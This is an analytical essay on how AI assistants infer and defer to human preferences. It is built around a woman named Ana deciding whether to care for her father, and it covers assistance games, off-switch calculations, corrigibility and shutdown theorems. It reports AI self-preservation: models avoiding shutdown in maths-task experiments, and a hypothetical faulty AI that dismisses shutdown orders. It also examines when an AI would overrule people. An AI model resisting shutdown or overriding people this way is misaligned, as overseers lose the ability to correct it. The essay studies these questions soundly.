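In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral views about its retirement and made several requests, including a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published a support page. But it also wrote that addressing behaviour like Opus 4's partly involves training models to relate to such situations more positively. A model trained this way may answer calmly because it doesn't object to retirement, or because it has learned to give calm answers. The interview alone can't show which. Even if the developer has good intentions, this is the kind of self-endorsing procedure that Ana's manipulator could use.

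Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under these commitments, in January 2026. In its interviews, Claude Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically. The company posts the essays unedited, though it can veto them, and has kept the model available to paying users. It calls interviews an imperfect way to learn about preferences because the answers can depend on the context and whether the model trusts the company.

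Opus 3 expressed a general interest before anyone mentioned a blog, so that interest is better evidence than its later agreement. It is still hard to know where the interest came from. Anthropic describes Opus 3 as prone to philosophical monologues, and one would expect a model trained into such a character to want somewhere to publish them, whether or not there was anything more behind the wish.

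A preference that comes from training can still be real. Ana's devotion to her family comes partly from her upbringing, and nobody thinks it counts for less because of that. But if the people asking about a preference have also shaped the answer, and could shape it differently, they learn little from hearing it. Asking again in different words would show whether the answer is stable, but a thoroughly trained answer would be stable too. A more useful test would be to compare versions of a model that developers trained to talk about retirement in different ways. If the stated preference reversed whenever that training changed, it would mostly reflect the developer's choice. A preference that survived such changes would more plausibly be like Hardt's fixed part, although it might still come from other training or from patterns in the text the model first learned from.

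Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights doesn't depend on interpreting an interview correctly, and it allows the company to act later if the evidence about models' preferences improves.

### Ways out

*Fixing a starting point* works well when any answer would otherwise satisfy the loop. Before the assistant makes a forecast or Ana talks to her father, she can write down which way she leans and why. This takes ten minutes and gives everyone something to compare later answers with. Armstrong suggests a stricter version, in which the AI infers preferences only from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But if Ana's father had his stroke last month, the AI can learn little from her behaviour last year about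 how she wants to respond to it.

Another approach is to begin with imperfect rules and revise them gradually. *New year, new research agenda post* outlines a system that infers what people prefer, including how they want to be interpreted. The system then adjusts its rules of interpretation slightly in that direction and repeats the process. For example, a smoker might want the system to treat his craving for cigarettes as an addiction and not as a true preference. The post also argues that an AI can't avoid manipulating people without some understanding of their meta-preferences, because calling an influence manipulation means rejecting some of the preferences people reveal under it.

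Even if the assistant takes small steps, the result still depends on where it starts. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to what Ana concludes alone and 0.4 to what she concludes with her family. Whenever the first weight is above a half, she comes to want the assistant to use only the conclusions she reaches alone, and whenever it is below a half, only the ones she reaches with her family. If the assistant moves a tenth of the way towards her stated wish each time, the first weight rises from 0.6 to 0.64, then to about 0.68, and approaches 1. Had it started at 0.4, it would have approached 0. Small steps give Ana time to notice where the process is heading and object, but that only helps if she can still go back. A month of unpaid leave is therefore a better experiment than resigning, though even a month might change what she wants.

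*A default* can settle cases in which every answer fits or none does. If Ana and her father each insist on doing whatever the other prefers, they could agree that she decides about her job and he decides about his house. The default doesn't reveal a hidden preference. But someone has to choose it, and an assistant that chose the defaults could decide many outcomes while appearing to defer to everyone.

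If a forecast causes the problem, the assistant can tell Ana what to expect from each option instead of predicting which one she will take. It could say, "You would probably come to be content either way, partly because you tend to settle into whatever you have decided." That forecast remains true whichever option she chooses. She also learns from it that being content afterwards won't show that she chose correctly. The wording could still influence her, but the forecast's accuracy no longer depends on pushing her toward one option.

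Finally, Ana can end the loop by deciding, because a decision, unlike another prediction, doesn't have to match an answer that already exists. She could get the facts wrong, for instance by leaving her job without realizing that she could have kept it for three days a week. But if she has corrected such mistakes and several answers remain consistent, she can reasonably pick one and commit to it. Still, she asked the assistant what she wanted partly because she was too tired to decide, and handing the question back to her doesn't solve that problem.

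## When does uncertainty about preferences make an AI defer?

Ana's decision can end a loop only if the assistant then goes along with it. Developers could make that a rule, but some researchers have looked for a reason for the AI to defer that follows from its own goal. If an AI is trying to give Ana what she wants and isn't sure what that is, her decisions carry information it needs, so it should prefer to let her make them. The argument works in simple cases. How far it extends depends largely on how confident the AI is and how reliable it thinks she is.

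### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot, which can be any AI system. The human knows her own reward function, while the robot knows only how likely each possible reward function is. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the human's reward. Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the principles behind it: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

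Assistance games differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could watch someone make coffee every morning, infer her reward function and adopt it as its own, so that it tries to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it learns to make coffee for her. Second, the human in an assistance game has a reason to teach the robot, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as though nobody were watching.

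In one of the researchers' examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two paperclips if she were working alone. But a robot that saw this might make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

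The game assumes that the human knows what she wants. Ana may not, and if her preferences depend on what the assistant does, it has no fixed reward function to learn. The case for deference is therefore easiest to see in a smaller decision, where she would recognize a good answer.

### The off switch

Suppose the assistant has found a night carer for Ana's father. It estimates a 60% chance that hiring the carer would leave Ana 10 points better off and a 40% chance that it would leave her 10 points worse off, perhaps because her father would hate having a stranger in the house. The assistant can hire the carer, drop the idea, or propose it to Ana and wait for her answer.

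Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a choice with this structure. In their version, a robot can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If Ana always judges correctly, the assistant's options are worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

dropping the idea: 0

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

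Deferring is worth 4 points more than acting because Ana blocks the plan exactly when it would have left her 10 points worse off. The assistant's goal is for the plan to go ahead only if it is good for her, and her refusal shows that it isn't, so the assistant defers without needing a separate preference for obedience.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs about the value U of the plan. If the human approves whenever U is zero or more and refuses otherwise, deferring is never worse than the robot's best alternative. The gain is

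Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

which is the smaller of 6 and 4 in Ana's case. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

The robot has a reason to defer only if the human's choice depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning disabled the robot half the time regardless of its plans, waiting to see whether lightning struck would be worth 1 point, while acting at once would be worth 2. A robot that treats the human as a random event in the environment therefore has no reason to defer to her.

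Even an AI that is confident about what someone wants has some reason to ask first, but the reason may be slight. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind assistance games, in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking adds only half a point.

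### How many mistakes can deference survive?

People sometimes approve bad plans and reject good ones. Suppose Ana gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. More generally, if the assistant is confident to degree p that the plan is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least a half, deferring is better if

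e < 1 − p

So the assistant defers only if it expects Ana to be wrong less often than it would be by going ahead.

| Assistant's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring if Ana never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An assistant that is 60% sure it is right will defer to someone who is wrong a third of the time. If it is 95% sure, it will overrule anyone it expects to be wrong more than 5% of the time.

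Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, following the Boltzmann rule that developers use to fit reward models. With β at 0.2, a person answers wrongly about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake but only 2% of the time when 20 are. An assistant that was 95% confident would therefore settle the 10-point question itself and ask about the 20-point one. But Ana may be least reliable on the largest decision she faces.

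The paper also derives a formula for the gain from deferring when the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is σ² times a measure of how strongly the human's approval depends on the plan's value, minus |μ| times the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the human is more discerning, and less reason when it expects the plan to be very good or very bad.

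An AI is sometimes plainly right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the general trade-off. An AI may reason better than people and process information faster, as in millisecond share trading, but people know more about what they want.

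Developers can't make an AI safely deferential just by making it unsure of everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for the human but made it worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was steeper when the robot had more options.

### Fully updated deference

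The table suggests that an assistant that works with Ana for years will defer to her less as it learns more about her. Yudkowsky calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once an AI has learned all it can about people's preferences, it learns nothing new from their objections, as in his heroin example, and it has no further reason to defer.

Suppose the assistant could investigate the carer question by itself and would then be wrong at a rate a. Its own decision would be worth 6 − 10a, compared with 6 − 10e for Ana's. If it expects to be wrong 1% of the time and Ana 5% of the time, it prefers its own decision. It is still only 60% sure of the plan before investigating, so its current uncertainty does not guarantee that it will defer. The off-switch game avoids this problem because the human is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge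 as an important limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

If the assistant's confidence is justified, this may be no loss. An assistant that is right 95% of the time serves Ana slightly better by acting than by deferring to her if she is wrong 10% of the time (9 points against 8.5). But suppose the assistant is 95% confident about plans that are good only 60% of the time. It makes the same calculation and acts, and Ana gets 2 points on average instead of the 5 she would have got if it had deferred. The assistant can't distinguish the two cases because it has only its own confidence to rely on.

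Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dangerous case with an AI whose attempt to learn human preferences has gone badly wrong. The AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has something to learn from people until they tell it the colour is red. After that, it knows everything its goal requires, and their horror at the paperclips doesn't change what it does.

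### When the AI's model leaves out the truth

An AI gets into this position if the truth about a person isn't among the possibilities it considers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it thinks she would most want. If its model is right and she sometimes makes mistakes, it outperforms a robot that always obeys. In the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones.

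The result changes if the robot's model lacks some feature the person cares about. Suppose three carers are available, and each costs £2 an hour more and lives five miles further away than the one before. Ana asks for the middle one, who used to work on a stroke ward, but her assistant scores carers only by a weighted sum of cost and distance. If Ana prefers low cost and short distances, the first carer scores best, and if she prefers the opposite, the third does. No weights make the middle one the single best choice, so the assistant treats Ana's request as a mistake.

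In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models of people were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. This suggests that it is better to give an AI too complex a model of people than too simple a one. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, checks whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if it often can't. This improved results for robots with missing features.

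The check depends on the rest of the robot's software working. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error. A person's preferences take one of two equally likely forms. A risky action is worth 2 under the first and −50 under the second, while a safe action is worth 1 under both. There is a one in ten chance that someone has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the AI's reward formula, which makes the AI value the risky action at 54 instead of −50 under the second form.

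The faulty AI thinks the risky action is best whichever preferences the person has. If she orders it to shut down, it learns nothing about her preferences from the order, treats it as one of her occasional mistakes, and ignores it. She then loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points. She can never gain more than 2 points, so she expects to lose overall whatever instructions she gives. If the AI always obeyed the shutdown order, she could tell it to take the safe action and then shut it down before it did any damage. She would get 1 point with a working AI and nothing with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

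The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers have debated whether these AIs' ability to disobey is an advantage or a flaw. It is an advantage only if the AI's model is good. Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, so an off switch that depends on everything else working is of little use.

### Russell's reply

In his exchange with Yudkowsky on Astral Codex Ten, Russell says the paperclip example misunderstands the proposal. An AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal zero probability. It should instead begin with a *weak prior*, an initial belief spread over a very wide range of possible preferences, and narrow that range gradually. While it is unsure, it will act cautiously and ask permission.

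The difference between a small probability and zero matters here. Suppose the assistant starts with a one in a million probability that Ana's father would rather fall than live with a stranger, and each of his protests is ten times as likely if that is true as if it is false. After six protests, the probability is about 50%. If it had started at zero, it would have stayed there however many times he protested.

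Russell adds that a near miss could still be very good. If the AI's final goal gives people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably do far better than they would alone. This is true by his definition of a near miss, but the definition is demanding, because a proxy can match someone's values almost everywhere and still rank a terrible outcome highest.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects to learn enough to justify asking, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also predict that point and act on the prediction in advance. He believes that any rule people currently know how to state for learning human preferences would lead an AI to something far from those preferences. A perfect rule would produce an AI that deserved to be trusted with everything, but that AI still wouldn't let anyone correct it, even to add a line of code its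 designers had left out.

Astral Codex Ten takes the central disagreement to be whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's reply seems right about preferences that the designers merely thought unlikely, but it is less convincing about the AI's model of how people make mistakes. If the assistant assumes that Ana's father protests just as much whether or not he minds the carer, his protests are no evidence of what he wants, and a broad prior over his preferences doesn't help. The prior would also have to cover the ways people go wrong, and the assistant can't separate those from what people want by behaviour alone. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule anyone could state is much stronger, though, and he offers no proof of it in the exchange.

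### Why deference isn't guaranteed

Neth raises two further difficulties, which can arise even if the AI considers every possibility. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gave extra weight to worst cases, as many people do, might refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. However small that possibility is, there is some situation in which the AI should turn down free information.

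The AI may also misread the person. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and there is a chance n that he hears her "yes" as "no" or the reverse. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41n and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once n exceeds about 1.2%. If he is as unsure as in the first version of the example, asking is worth 18 − 26n and booking outright is worth 10, so asking is better until n reaches about 31%.

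These arguments show that deference can fail, but not that it usually will. A little noise matters only when the AI was already confident enough to gain little by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, under several models of human error, that an AI won't defer to an imperfect person unless it is uncertain, which supports the link between uncertainty and deference.

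*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the AI different private information and finds that telling the human more can make the AI defer less. This doesn't necessarily harm the human, because extra information never lowers what the two can achieve with their best joint strategy. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone.

### Accepting correction as a goal

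Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a different standard, *corrigibility*, in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists its requirements. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. A corrigible AI accepts correction even when it is sure that the person is wrong, whereas an AI in an assistance game accepts correction because the person is probably right.

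This works like insurance. In the earlier example, an assistant was 95% confident that its plans were good, and Ana was wrong 10% of the time. Deferring to her lost half a point if that confidence was justified and gained 3 points if only 60% of the plans were good. A rule of always deferring is therefore better if more than one in seven of the assistant's confident judgements are overconfident in this way. If the assistant's confidence already reflected this, it would be lower. Developers might have evidence that the assistant lacks, such as having seen similar models overestimate themselves.

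It is harder to say how to build such an AI. An obvious method is to reward it for shutting down, but Carey shows that if the reward is large, the AI will shut itself down even when it is working properly. One can try to match the reward exactly to what the AI would have gained by continuing, so that it is indifferent. But then the smallest incidental advantage can determine whether it shuts down or continues.

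Elliott Thornley makes the difficulty precise in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether the button is pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether it is pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. One theorem shows that an agent will try to keep running if it prefers what it expects to happen then to what it expects to happen if it is shut down, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get itself shut down.

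### Is shutdown really so hard?

Thorstad doubts that these results support the fear that people could not shut down an AI in time to prevent a catastrophe. He compares Thornley's agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may want to respect the request even without that evidence.

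He is similarly unconvinced by experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and continued with the problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind found that explaining to three models how to comply removed the behaviour.

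Thorstad points out that this was one task with nothing serious at stake and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The results suggest that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. They are weaker evidence about how future models will behave, since newer models have replaced all three and the experiment didn't test what a model does when it has a strong reason of its own to continue.

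Thorstad also objects that some solutions make agents perform worse. Thornley and others have trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown. In a small grid where agents collect coins, such an agent chooses at random between a two-step run and a five-step run, although it could collect more in the longer one. Thorstad calls the lost performance a *safety tax* and notes that it can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Whether the loss is justified depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which is the point in dispute.

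Thorstad's argument about requests is a good answer to anyone who treats Thornley's theorem as a prediction. But it assumes that the AI takes the request as evidence or cares about it for its own sake. Carey's faulty AI receives a clear order and dismisses it as a mistake. Thorstad replies that those who expect a catastrophe have to show that an AI would be so confused, or so indifferent to people, that it would ignore an emphatic warning. A cautious developer might say instead that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the AI. Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to catastrophes, so an assistant that posed no such danger could still hire a carer whom Ana had turned down.

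### Deference in developers' own rules

Current assistants aren't built as players in an assistance game. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Developers instead describe the deference they want in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

These documents combine both approaches. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its own judgement, which is close to corrigibility. Claude may still disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. Both documents leave decisions about a user's own life to the user, while the assistant judges what to ask and which considerations to raise.

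Suppose Ana tells the assistant at two in the morning to send her resignation letter. It can remind her that she hasn't yet asked about working three days a week and suggest waiting until after breakfast. If she still wants to send the letter, the assistant should do so, even if it is 95% sure that she will regret it. The car should not defer to the toddler in the same way. Neither document sets an error rate at which an AI should disregard a person's instructions, so the assistant has to judge how far an exhausted adult is from either case.

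## When does help with preferences become deciding for the person?

An assistant that always obeys Ana can still largely decide for her whether to resign. It may send her resignation letter only when she tells it to, but by then it may have chosen which facts she saw, which options she compared and which of her worries it kept bringing up.

### A scale of assistance

The kinds of help below run from the least to the most that an assistant could do.

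| What the assistant does | In Ana's case | What remains hers | How it could steer her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Tells her that her employer lets carers work three days a week | Working out what the facts mean for her | By leaving some out |
| Asks questions | "What would you miss most if you left?" | The answers | By asking only about losses |
| Points out inconsistencies | She says she wants to keep working but has turned down two promotions | Which side to revise, if either | By treating one side as the mistake |
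| Describes her values | "You seem to need to be useful to people who rely on you" | Accepting, correcting or rejecting the description | By offering one she would like to be true |
| Recommends | Advises her to take unpaid leave | The choice | By making refusal seem unreasonable |
| Acts on a prediction | Resigns for her because it expects her to decide that way | A chance to object afterwards | By choosing before she does |

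The last row is the only one in which the assistant acts without Ana, and sometimes that is fine. If she has told it to keep her father's prescriptions filled, it acts on a prediction every month, but she made the important decision when she gave it the job. She hasn't asked it to decide whether she should resign, and she couldn't easily take a resignation back.

The earlier rows are not safe just because she has the last word. An assistant that never mentions the three-day week has probably done more to settle her decision than one that openly recommends resigning, because she can't question an omission she doesn't know about. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said the main obstacle for one approach to building safe AI would be trusting the information an AI supplies. He ranked this ahead of the later problem of modelling what a person would endorse.

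Pointing out an inconsistency doesn't show how to resolve it. Ana could revise what she says about work, regret the promotions, or decide that she wants two things that conflict. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is driven by her own ambition or by pressure from other people.

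A description of Ana's values may help when she can't find the words, but she might accept it only because it sounds wise. Edelman and colleagues warn that over a long conversation it becomes hard to separate the preferences a user would have reported anyway from suggestions she merely accepted. An assistant could reduce this problem by tracking who raised each point. If the idea that Ana needs to be useful came from the assistant, she should know that before she plans her life around it.

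### How much of the thinking should an AI do?

Some alignment researchers want AI to let people work out their own values and to protect the conditions in which they do so. The AI would keep people safe, give them time and avoid closing off options. People could still use AI to help them reflect, but they would choose when and how, without being forced by companies competing to deploy it. For example, Ana's assistant might find a temporary carer so that she has a month to think.

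Others think people want freedom from manipulation mainly because they know of no safe way to let an AI work on their values. If Ana could trust an assistant's arguments to lead her somewhere good, she might be happy to listen and save herself months of worry. That is reasonable to want, but such trust is hard to establish. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish an AI's genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. Until researchers can answer it, people who would welcome such arguments have nearly as much reason for caution as people who wouldn't.

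As a compromise, the AI could first learn how a person wants to decide. Ana may not know whether to leave her job, but she may know that she wants to sleep, talk to her brother and hear both sides. The AI would help her do this and learn the rest of her preferences from the conclusions she reaches. However, she could be wrong about how to decide. She might insist on working everything out alone when an outsider's argument would have helped.

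Wei Dai, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the vast majority of people lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and he expects AI to make this worse or not improve it enough. That is a sweeping judgement about people's deepest values, but a few accurate facts and a week of sleep would probably improve Ana's decision a good deal, even if she never settled any philosophical question.

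Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* presents an argument for handing decisions over to an AI altogether, which it then rejects. The argument is that forecasters and insurers do better by relying on records of similar cases than on hunches, and perhaps people would live better that way too. People neglect the distant future, are confused about morality, coordinate badly and often fail to get what they want. If an AI did better in all these ways, insisting on choosing for oneself would mean caring more about the process than the result.

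Cosmos Institute replies that choosing, including choosing badly, is part of how people develop judgement and become who they are. A person who received perfect outcomes from a machine would miss out on this. The reply is persuasive when Ana is deciding whether to become her father's carer, which will shape the rest of her life, but much weaker when she is comparing two insurance policies. It also doesn't show that advice takes a choice away from her, since people often take advice from friends and still regard their decisions as their own.

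Some people really would rather hand a decision over, and telling them they must make their own choices is also a way of deciding for them. But autonomy is useful even to someone who doesn't value it for its own sake. If the assistant has misunderstood Ana, she has a chance to notice when it asks her to understand and approve a plan.

### An advisor, a questioner or a steward

A shopper who cares about animal welfare may not have time to find out which eggs are really free range, so she goes by the picture on the box. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software for people like her. The software would ask what matters to her, derive rules from her answers, gather the facts and rank her options by how well they fit those rules.

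Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Their advisor would tell a user what she ought to do if she holds certain principles, whereas Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict. They argue that the advisor would respect the user's autonomy, and even enhance it, because she supplies the principles.

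This works well for eggs, where the shopper has a clear principle and lacks only facts. Ana has several principles that conflict. Suppose leaving her job scores 9 for family and 3 for work, while staying scores 4 for family and 9 for work. If family counts for 50%, staying wins by 6.5 to 6. If family counts for 60%, leaving wins by 6.6 to 6. Few people could say which of those weights is right for them, so the ranking would depend on a number Ana had more or less invented. An advisor that explained this would help her more than one that only announced the winner.

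In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which questions a person's reasons instead of applying her principles for her. It might ask Ana why she thinks a good daughter has to do the nights herself, and whether she would expect the same of her brother. She might then give up a principle that an advisor would have taken as given. She also does more of the reasoning herself, which is good for her judgement but hard when she came for help because she was exhausted.

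Asking Ana questions doesn't always leave more of the decision to her than giving her advice does. An assistant that never states an opinion can still lead her to one through the questions it picks, and she may not notice. With a ranking, she can at least see what the assistant is recommending. The two designs also overlap, since Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor asks questions too and can present a range of options along with the one it recommends.

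Edelman and colleagues want assistants to act as *value stewards*. They worry about *value collapse*, in which people drift from the many things they originally cared about towards a few thin targets that are easy to optimise. If a user says she wants to live healthily, a steward would ask what she values about being healthy. If she wants to enjoy moving around, a plan built on blood-test results would be aimed at the wrong goal.

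To find such values, a steward would ask what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice that matters to her. Edelman and colleagues report that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with interviews run by a language model. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but after reflection they talked about whether the girl would have a chance to consult trusted people with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

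That result is encouraging on a very divisive subject, but it shows only that people accepted the process. The interviewer may have suggested some of the values rather than uncovering ones people already held. The method also excludes anything a person wants only as a means to something else, such as wealth. This keeps out slogans and passing impulses, but it gives whoever designs the steward a say in which of Ana's wants count. If she said she wanted the director's job, the steward would have to work out whether that was one of her values or a distraction from them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

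### Telling help from steering

Each of these designs could help Ana or manipulate her. Several tests might tell the difference.

*Later approval* is the most obvious test. If Ana is glad a year later that the assistant influenced her, perhaps the influence was legitimate. But suppose 90 out of every 100 people in her position come to approve of whichever choice they made, because they adapt to it. One assistant hides the three-day week and talks everybody into leaving. Another exaggerates the strain of caring and talks everybody into staying. A third gives accurate information and lets each person choose. All three get 90% approval, so we can't use later approval to tell help from deception.

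A developer could tell people afterwards what the assistant had done and ask again. Some would object, but others might say they are glad it lied because they can't imagine living differently now. Disapproval is also unreliable: if Ana leaves after excellent advice and her father dies six weeks later, she may blame the assistant for a decision that was sensible at the time. Later approval is useful evidence when people know what happened and could have ended up disapproving, but it can't be the only test. The same problem affects any objective that scores an AI by the preferences people end up with.

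*Approval in advance* avoids this because the influence hasn't yet changed the person who judges it. On Sunday afternoon, Ana might tell the assistant to argue with her if she tries to resign late at night. She knows what she is agreeing to, and why. It is harder for her to approve arguments she hasn't heard, or becoming someone she can't yet imagine. Requiring advance approval would also rule out some welcome surprises, such as a question that made her see her father differently. And the assistant may have influenced her consent by how it asked.

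The *transparency* test is whether the influence would still work if Ana knew about it. A set of stories about miserable carers would lose much of its force if the assistant added that it had left out the happy ones. News of the three-day week would be just as useful if she knew why the assistant had mentioned it. This seems the best everyday test, because an assistant can apply it before it speaks. But it is not always enough, since Ana might know that a film about a stroke ward was meant to frighten her and still be unable to put it out of her mind. An AI may also be unaware of how it is influencing her, and so be unable to tell her.

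*Reversibility* limits the damage when the other tests fail, which is why unpaid leave is a safer first step than resignation. But even if her employer holds her job open for a year, she might change so much in that time that she no longer wants to return. Staying in the job can also be irreversible, because once her father dies she can't get back the year she could have spent with him.

The test for *openness to several outcomes* is whether people with different leanings could end up in different places. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 people who lean towards leaving and 100 who lean towards staying. If 80 from each group end up leaving, the assistant is probably pushing everyone the same way. If 80 from the first group and 25 from the second leave, people's own leanings still matter. But the developer should also worry if everyone in the first group leaves and no one in the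 second does, because an assistant that flattered everyone would produce the same result. The test suits values better than facts, since everyone should come away knowing facts like the three-day week, whichever way they lean.

The tests catch different failures, so an assistant that passed all of them would deserve less suspicion than one that passed only one. But the tests probably could never add up to a definition. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the ordinary distinction between guidance and manipulation is deeply incoherent because it depends on mistaken intuitions about free will. Good and bad advice both work by changing what happens in Ana's brain, but people tend to picture a self that guidance leaves free to choose and manipulation overrides. If the argument is right, developers shouldn't expect to find an exact formula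 for manipulation that they can put into an AI's objective. They could still forbid an assistant to lie to Ana or hide relevant facts from her, because those rules don't depend on a theory of free will.

### When there is no preference to find

All of this assumes that Ana is trying to discover something or to avoid being pushed away from it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks what AI can contribute when the problem lies in the choice itself. He assumes that the person is rational and that the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. These assumptions favor the AI, so any limits he finds are hard to attribute to flaws in current models.

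| Type of choice | What makes it what it is | What an assistant can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One option is better, or they are equally good, and the person can in principle tell | Find facts faster, predict outcomes better, help her get clear about what she values | Which care agency to use once she knows what she needs |
| Hard | The options are *on a par*: comparable, but neither better nor equal | Help her find a reason to commit to one | Becoming a doctor or a philosopher |
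| Transformative | She can't know what an option is worth to her until she has lived it, and living it may change what she values | Report how it went for others, which leaves the choice open | Becoming a parent |

In easy choices, an AI can sometimes predict a preference without considering the reasons for it, as Netflix does when it shows how well a film matches a viewer. Villiger points out that this gets harder as the options become less alike. It is easier to predict which of two films someone would rather watch than whether she would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom, because there are fewer records of people choosing between such different things, and even fewer of people choosing between a career and a father.

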